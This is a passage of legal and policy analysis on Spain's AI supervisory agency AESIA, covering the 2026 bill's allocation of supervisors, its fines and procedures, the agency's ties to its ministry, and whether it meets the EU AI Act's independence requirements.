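| Data protection agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Bans on scraping facial images and on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data; most other biometric systems; migration and border control |
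| General Council of the Judiciary, the judges' governing body | Bans on predicting crime from personal profiles and on live facial recognition by police, outside the exceptions; AI in law enforcement and the courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator (CNMV) | Credit scoring by the firms each one supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
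| Existing product safety authorities | AI in products they already regulate, except radio equipment, which goes to AESIA |

AESIA is also the default authority for any duty under the AI Act that the article does not assign to another body (article 5.2.h), and for any new ban until the Council of Ministers chooses an authority for it (article 5.9). If a retailer scored its customers' credit but was not supervised by the Bank of Spain or the CNMV, AESIA would apparently handle the case. The agency would also have to step in for any product safety authority that reported a lack of staff, money or technical means (article 5.8). That could become a heavy burden, since AESIA's founding plan provided for 41 people.

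A separate provision makes AESIA responsible for systems used to influence elections, but only once its legal form has changed. The Labour Inspectorate keeps its functions, as it does under the statute.

Article 6 makes AESIA Spain's single contact point for the European Commission and other member states. It would collect reports from the Spanish authorities on fines, banned practices and resources, and chair a joint committee of the supervisors. But it could not use the committee to give orders, because the committee's decisions do not bind the judges' council or the independent authorities (article 8.8).

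Complaints would also go through AESIA. Anyone could report a suspected breach at a single window, and AESIA would have ten working days to pass the report to the right authority (article 9.5). The person who made the report would not become a party to any resulting sanction case (article 9.3).

The ministry would keep one task, serving as notifying authority through its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Secretariat of State (article 4). The national accreditation body, ENAC, would help the directorate assess the certifying bodies. The existing notifying authorities would continue for products that already have their own safety rules.

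### What a fine would look like

The bill sorts breaches into three grades and gives the most serious grade two ceilings (article 30).

| Breach | Fixed ceiling | Share of worldwide yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious: using AI in a banned way | €35 million | 7% |
| Very serious: failing to report a serious incident | €15 million | 3% |
| Serious: for example, an undisclosed chatbot | €7.5 million | 1% |
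| Minor: for example, incomplete answers to an authority | €500,000 | 0.5% |

The limit for a large company is the higher of the two figures, but the authority may use the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The chatbot company's maximum fine would be 20 million euros if its turnover were 2 billion, and could be 100,000 if its turnover were 10 million. The AI Act would allow up to 15 million or 3% of turnover for the same breach, so the government chose a milder scale for this kind of case.

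AESIA would handle the case much as the statute provides, but with deadlines. It could make preliminary inquiries (article 36) and, once it opened the case, would have 18 months to decide it, or nine months for a minor breach (article 35). If it missed the deadline, the case would lapse, but AESIA could open a new one within the limitation period, which is three years for a serious breach. The company could reduce the proposed fine by 25% by admitting responsibility and by another 25% by paying early, so a fine of 100,000 euros would fall to 50,000. To keep the discount, it would have to give up its appeals, including a challenge in court (article 40). AESIA would publish the penalties imposed by all the supervisors (article 34).

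Public bodies would not pay fines. Under article 39 of the bill, the supervisor would declare the breach, issue a warning and order measures to stop it or correct its effects. This would nearly reverse the statute, under which AESIA can stop a public system but can only give an opinion on a private one. The bill does not expressly repeal article 26.a of the statute, so AESIA might still issue binding reports on public systems as well as the new warnings.

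## The tie to the ministry and the question of independence

AESIA can order a ministry to switch off an algorithm, but it also answers to a ministry. Its attachment (*adscripción*) is the legal tie that places a public body under a ministry, which directs its policy and checks its results. The 2023 decree established this attachment in its single article, in article 1 of the statute, and in an amendment to the rules on the ministry's internal structure. All three named the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, acting through the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. That ministry ceased to exist eleven weeks after the statute came into force.

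### From one ministry to another

Pedro Sánchez formed a new government in November 2023, and Royal Decree 829/2023 of 20 November split the old ministry into a Ministry of Digital Transformation and an economy ministry that also took over trade. On 29 December the civil service portfolio moved from the finance ministry to the digital ministry, which took its present name, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service. Royal Decree 210/2024 of 27 February then set out its internal structure. The Secretariat of State survived these changes, and the ministry still listed it in November 2026 in the site menu of a press release, *Los países iberoamericanos aprueban en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026).

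| Period | Ministry | Minister | Secretary of state and president of AESIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2023 | Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | Nadia Calviño | Carme Artigas |
| November and December 2023 | Digital Transformation | José Luis Escrivá | Carme Artigas |
| Turn of the year to September 2024 | Digital Transformation and the Civil Service | José Luis Escrivá | María Teresa Ledo Turiel |
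| From September 2024 | Digital Transformation and the Civil Service | Óscar López | María González Veracruz |

López was still digital minister in June 2026, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026). González Veracruz was still president when the Council changed directors in December 2025.

AESIA thus had three presidents in about a year, and nobody chose any of them for the agency's sake.

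### How the old names still work

The statute still refers to the abolished ministries throughout. This causes few problems, because Spanish reorganisation decrees normally provide that a reference to an abolished body means whichever body has taken over its powers. The digital ministry therefore funds AESIA under a provision that names its predecessor, and Council seats assigned to abolished ministries likewise pass to their successors.

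| Seats in article 15 | Ministry that fills them now |
|---|---|
| Four for Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | Digital Transformation and the Civil Service |
| One for Finance and Civil Service | Finance |
| One for Industry, Trade and Tourism | Industry and Tourism |

The economy ministry has no seat, although it took over half of the first ministry in the table and the trade portfolio of the third. The statute gives several outside checks to the "Ministry of Finance and Civil Service". Most concern money or property and stayed with finance, but because of the civil service move, any that concern civil service matters may now belong to AESIA's own ministry.

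The government had a good opportunity to update the names in June 2026, when BOE's *Real Decreto 466/2026* (2026) revised the rules of fourteen autonomous bodies and four state agencies. It also moved an IT division within the digital ministry, but did not change AESIA's statute. The decree's main aim was to bring older bodies into line with Law 40/2015, which AESIA had followed from the start. But it also reorganised the state agency for digital administration, whose statute was recent too.

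Another reorganisation may come soon. Spain voted on 29 November 2026, and the new chambers first meet on 23 December, under BOE's *Real Decreto 806/2026* (2026). The next government must decide whether to keep a digital ministry. Only six of Europe's sixteen most influential countries have one, according to El Español's *La élite europea en política digital* (2026). The prime minister can decide this alone, because article 57 of Law 40/2015 lets him set the number, names and powers of ministries and secretariats of state by decree.

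What this would do to AESIA depends on where digital policy goes:

- **To the economy ministry.** Little would change, except that a different minister would appoint the Council and issue guidelines.
- **To the industry ministry.** It would add the presidency and the four digital seats to the seat it already has, which makes six of the nine votes.
- **To the finance ministry.** It would also have six votes, and the joint order of two ministries that approves the management contract would need only one.

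Abolishing the Secretariat of State would be more awkward, because article 12 ties the presidency to that office by name. If the government divided the office's work between two other offices, it would have to specify which one presides over AESIA. Until it did, the Council's highest-ranking member could chair meetings under article 15.5. That person probably could not propose a new director, since article 13.f gives this power to the agency's president.

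### What the statute offers by way of independence

Article 8.b gives AESIA "technical independence", based on the training, specialisation, professionalism and individual responsibility of its staff. These are qualities of good civil servants, but they do not protect the staff from interference. The same paragraph adds that the agency acts with full autonomy, but under article 8.a autonomy only means managing the resources at its disposal.

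Parliament had asked for the full independence foreseen in the budget law for 2022. The decree's preamble, as published in the BOE, summarises that law's description of the agency but does not mention independence.

Article 21.a of the statute requires the Control Committee to verify that AESIA works impartially, objectively and independently. But officials of the digital ministry can fill all three of the committee's seats, so they could be the ones certifying that AESIA is independent of their own ministry.

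The controls are much more concrete. The director answers to the president (article 23.1) and must run the agency in line with the ministry's guidelines (article 24.1.a). The ministry checks AESIA's results, and the finance ministry supervises the agency continuously through the state comptroller (article 50.3).

The state's legal service advises AESIA and represents it in court (article 51), as it does the ministries whose systems AESIA examines. Article 16.1.n lets the Council bring lawsuits, but subject to article 20.c of the law on administrative courts, which stops a dependent public body from suing the administration it depends on unless a law has given that body a special statute of autonomy. If a ministry ignored a binding report on its benefits algorithm, AESIA could not take the ministry to court.

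It is unclear how far the ministry's guidelines can go. A guideline to inspect software in schools before software in shops would be ordinary policy, but an order to close the file on a particular company would interfere in an individual case. The statute neither permits nor forbids such an order. The minister cannot decide a sanction case or hear an appeal against the director's decision (article 9.3), which is a real safeguard. But the director has no fixed term, and so would have little protection after refusing an improper order.

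### What the AI Act requires

Article 70 of the AI Act has applied to every national authority under the Act since August 2025. Authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. Member states must also give them adequate technical, financial and human resources and report on these to the European Commission every two years, as the Congreso de los Diputados noted in a dossier on the bill in August 2026. The article lets each state organise its authorities according to its own needs, as long as they respect these principles, and does not prescribe a legal form or a term of office.

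Article 74.8 is stricter. It covers high-risk AI in policing, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including systems meant to influence how people vote. For these systems, a state must choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for the police. The table compares the main conditions with AESIA's statute and with the guarantees that the 2026 bill would require in a new set of rules for the agency.

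| Issue | Directive 2016/680 | AESIA's statute | Second additional provision of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The authority takes none from anyone | The ministry sets guidelines | None in supervision, inspection and sanction work |
| Appointment | Transparent procedure | The president proposes, the Council votes | Transparent procedure |
| Term | At least four years | None | The new rules must set one |
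| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | No grounds listed | Closed list of grounds |
| Resources | Enough staff and money, with a separate public budget | The ministry pays until a law gives AESIA a budget | Enough staff, money and technical means |

AESIA meets none of the directive's conditions in full.

### Whether a state agency is enough

The case for the state agency starts from the difference between the two articles. The EU's legislators demanded protection from government in article 74.8 and could have done the same in article 70, but there they asked only for independence in the use of powers. They took that wording from the EU's general rules on product checks, and ordinary ministry departments often carry out those checks.

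The 2026 bill supports this reading. One of its supervisors, the Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds, is a department of the economy ministry, and the notifying authority, which is also subject to article 70, is part of the digital ministry. If a ministry department can meet the standard, a state agency with its own legal personality should be able to as well. Italy's AI law of September 2025 also gave the main roles to two government agencies, one for digital administration and one for cybersecurity.

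Accountability is another argument for the tie to the ministry. Choosing whom to inspect first, or how much to spend on helping small companies, involves political priorities, and voters can hold a minister responsible for those. The courts can review individual penalties in any case. The government adopted the decree in 2023 in accordance with the Council of State's opinion, so it left no obstacle raised by the Council unresolved. But that opinion came almost a year before the final AI Act, so it cannot settle whether AESIA complies with the Act.

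The argument against the tie is that AESIA may have to supervise systems its own ministry supports. The Secretariat of State promotes AI in business and government, and its Directorate-General for AI drafts the rules. If the Secretariat funded a system for public offices and AESIA's staff found that it treated some applicants unfairly, the director would have to publish or enforce a finding that embarrasses the agency's own president. This could influence the director even without an order from the president, because the director knows who proposes appointments and dismissals.

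The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against member states over this kind of pressure on data protection authorities. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state scrutiny of its authorities created a risk of political influence, and it held that the risk alone was enough. In 2012 it ruled against Austria, where a superior supervised the official who managed the authority's daily business, the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work. AESIA's director is at least as close to the government as that official was.

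Those judgments applied a standard of "complete independence", which Directive 2016/680 also uses but article 70 does not. The judgments are therefore strong evidence on policing, borders, courts and elections, but weaker on the rest of AESIA's work. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that states choose those authorities for the fields in article 74.8. The authorities had an interest in the outcome, but they already met the conditions.

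An ElHuffPost headline reported that the bill worried Spain's top data protection authority, who called on society to be vigilant. This general warning does not settle which legal form AESIA should have.

On balance, a state agency can satisfy article 70, but AESIA's statute makes this harder than necessary. Its most important omission is a short provision banning instructions in individual cases. Article 70 applies directly in Spain, so a director could already cite it to refuse an order to drop a case. It would be safer to write the ban into the statute and protect the director from dismissal for relying on it. AESIA in its present form is not enough for the fields in article 74.8.

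### The bill's answer

The government came close to admitting this in the bill's memorandum, which explains that border and justice systems go to the data protection agency and the judges' governing body because article 74.8 requires a special degree of independence. Election systems fall under the same rule, but the bill gives them to AESIA. To deal with this mismatch, the bill postpones AESIA's election role until the agency's new legal regime enters into force (eighth final provision, paragraph 2).

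If AESIA had already held the role during the November 2026 campaign, it might have had to examine a party's system for persuading undecided voters while its own president belonged to a government seeking re-election. Clearing the governing party or pursuing an opposition party would have looked partisan, even if the evidence supported the decision.

The postponement leaves it unclear who would supervise election systems before AESIA's reform. Article 5 of the bill does not assign these systems to any authority, and AESIA is the default authority for whatever that article leaves out. Read literally, these rules would make AESIA responsible for election systems from the first day. The specific rule on postponement should prevail over the general one, but then nobody would supervise these systems in the meantime. Expressly naming an interim authority, such as the data protection agency, would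 have avoided both results.

The memorandum describes a six-month limit for adapting AESIA to one of the public-law entities in article 84 of Law 40/2015. The operative text, published by Congreso de los Diputados, only requires the government to propose the adaptation within six months of the law's entry into force. The bill sets no date for completing it, so AESIA could remain as it is for years.

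The text also leaves the legal form open. Article 84 lists nearly every kind of state body, from autonomous bodies to public universities. The second additional provision narrows the choice by requiring public legal personality, separate assets, autonomy in management and administrative powers. That rules out funds without legal personality, and in practice also state companies and foundations, which operate mainly under private law. A consortium would need several partners, and a university would be absurd. Four forms remain:

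- **Autonomous body.** The ministry has strategic direction over it and evaluates its results, which fits badly with full independence.
- **Public business entity.** This form is meant for bodies that live largely from what they sell, and AESIA does not.
- **State agency.** AESIA already has all four attributes, so the wording does not strictly require it to change form. It would need new guarantees that go well beyond the present statute.
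- **Independent administrative authority.** This is the data protection agency's form, under article 109 of Law 40/2015.

An independent authority is the natural choice, because the bill requires full organic and functional independence. A body that takes no instructions when it inspects or penalises is hard to fit into a category designed to carry out government programmes. But the bill does not name the independent authority, though doing so would have taken only a few words. The drafters may have wanted to leave the choice open, or the ministries may not have agreed on it.

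The choice also determines who has to approve the reform. An independent authority needs a rule with the rank of law, whereas the government could amend the present statute by royal decree. The bill calls only for a "normative initiative", which could mean either.

The bill almost certainly lapsed in October, and a caretaker government cannot send new bills to parliament, so a reform by law will have to wait for the next cabinet. That cabinet could act sooner by decree to give the director a fixed term, list the grounds for dismissal and ban instructions in individual cases, without creating a new body. A later government could also remove those protections by decree, which is the main reason to put them in a law.
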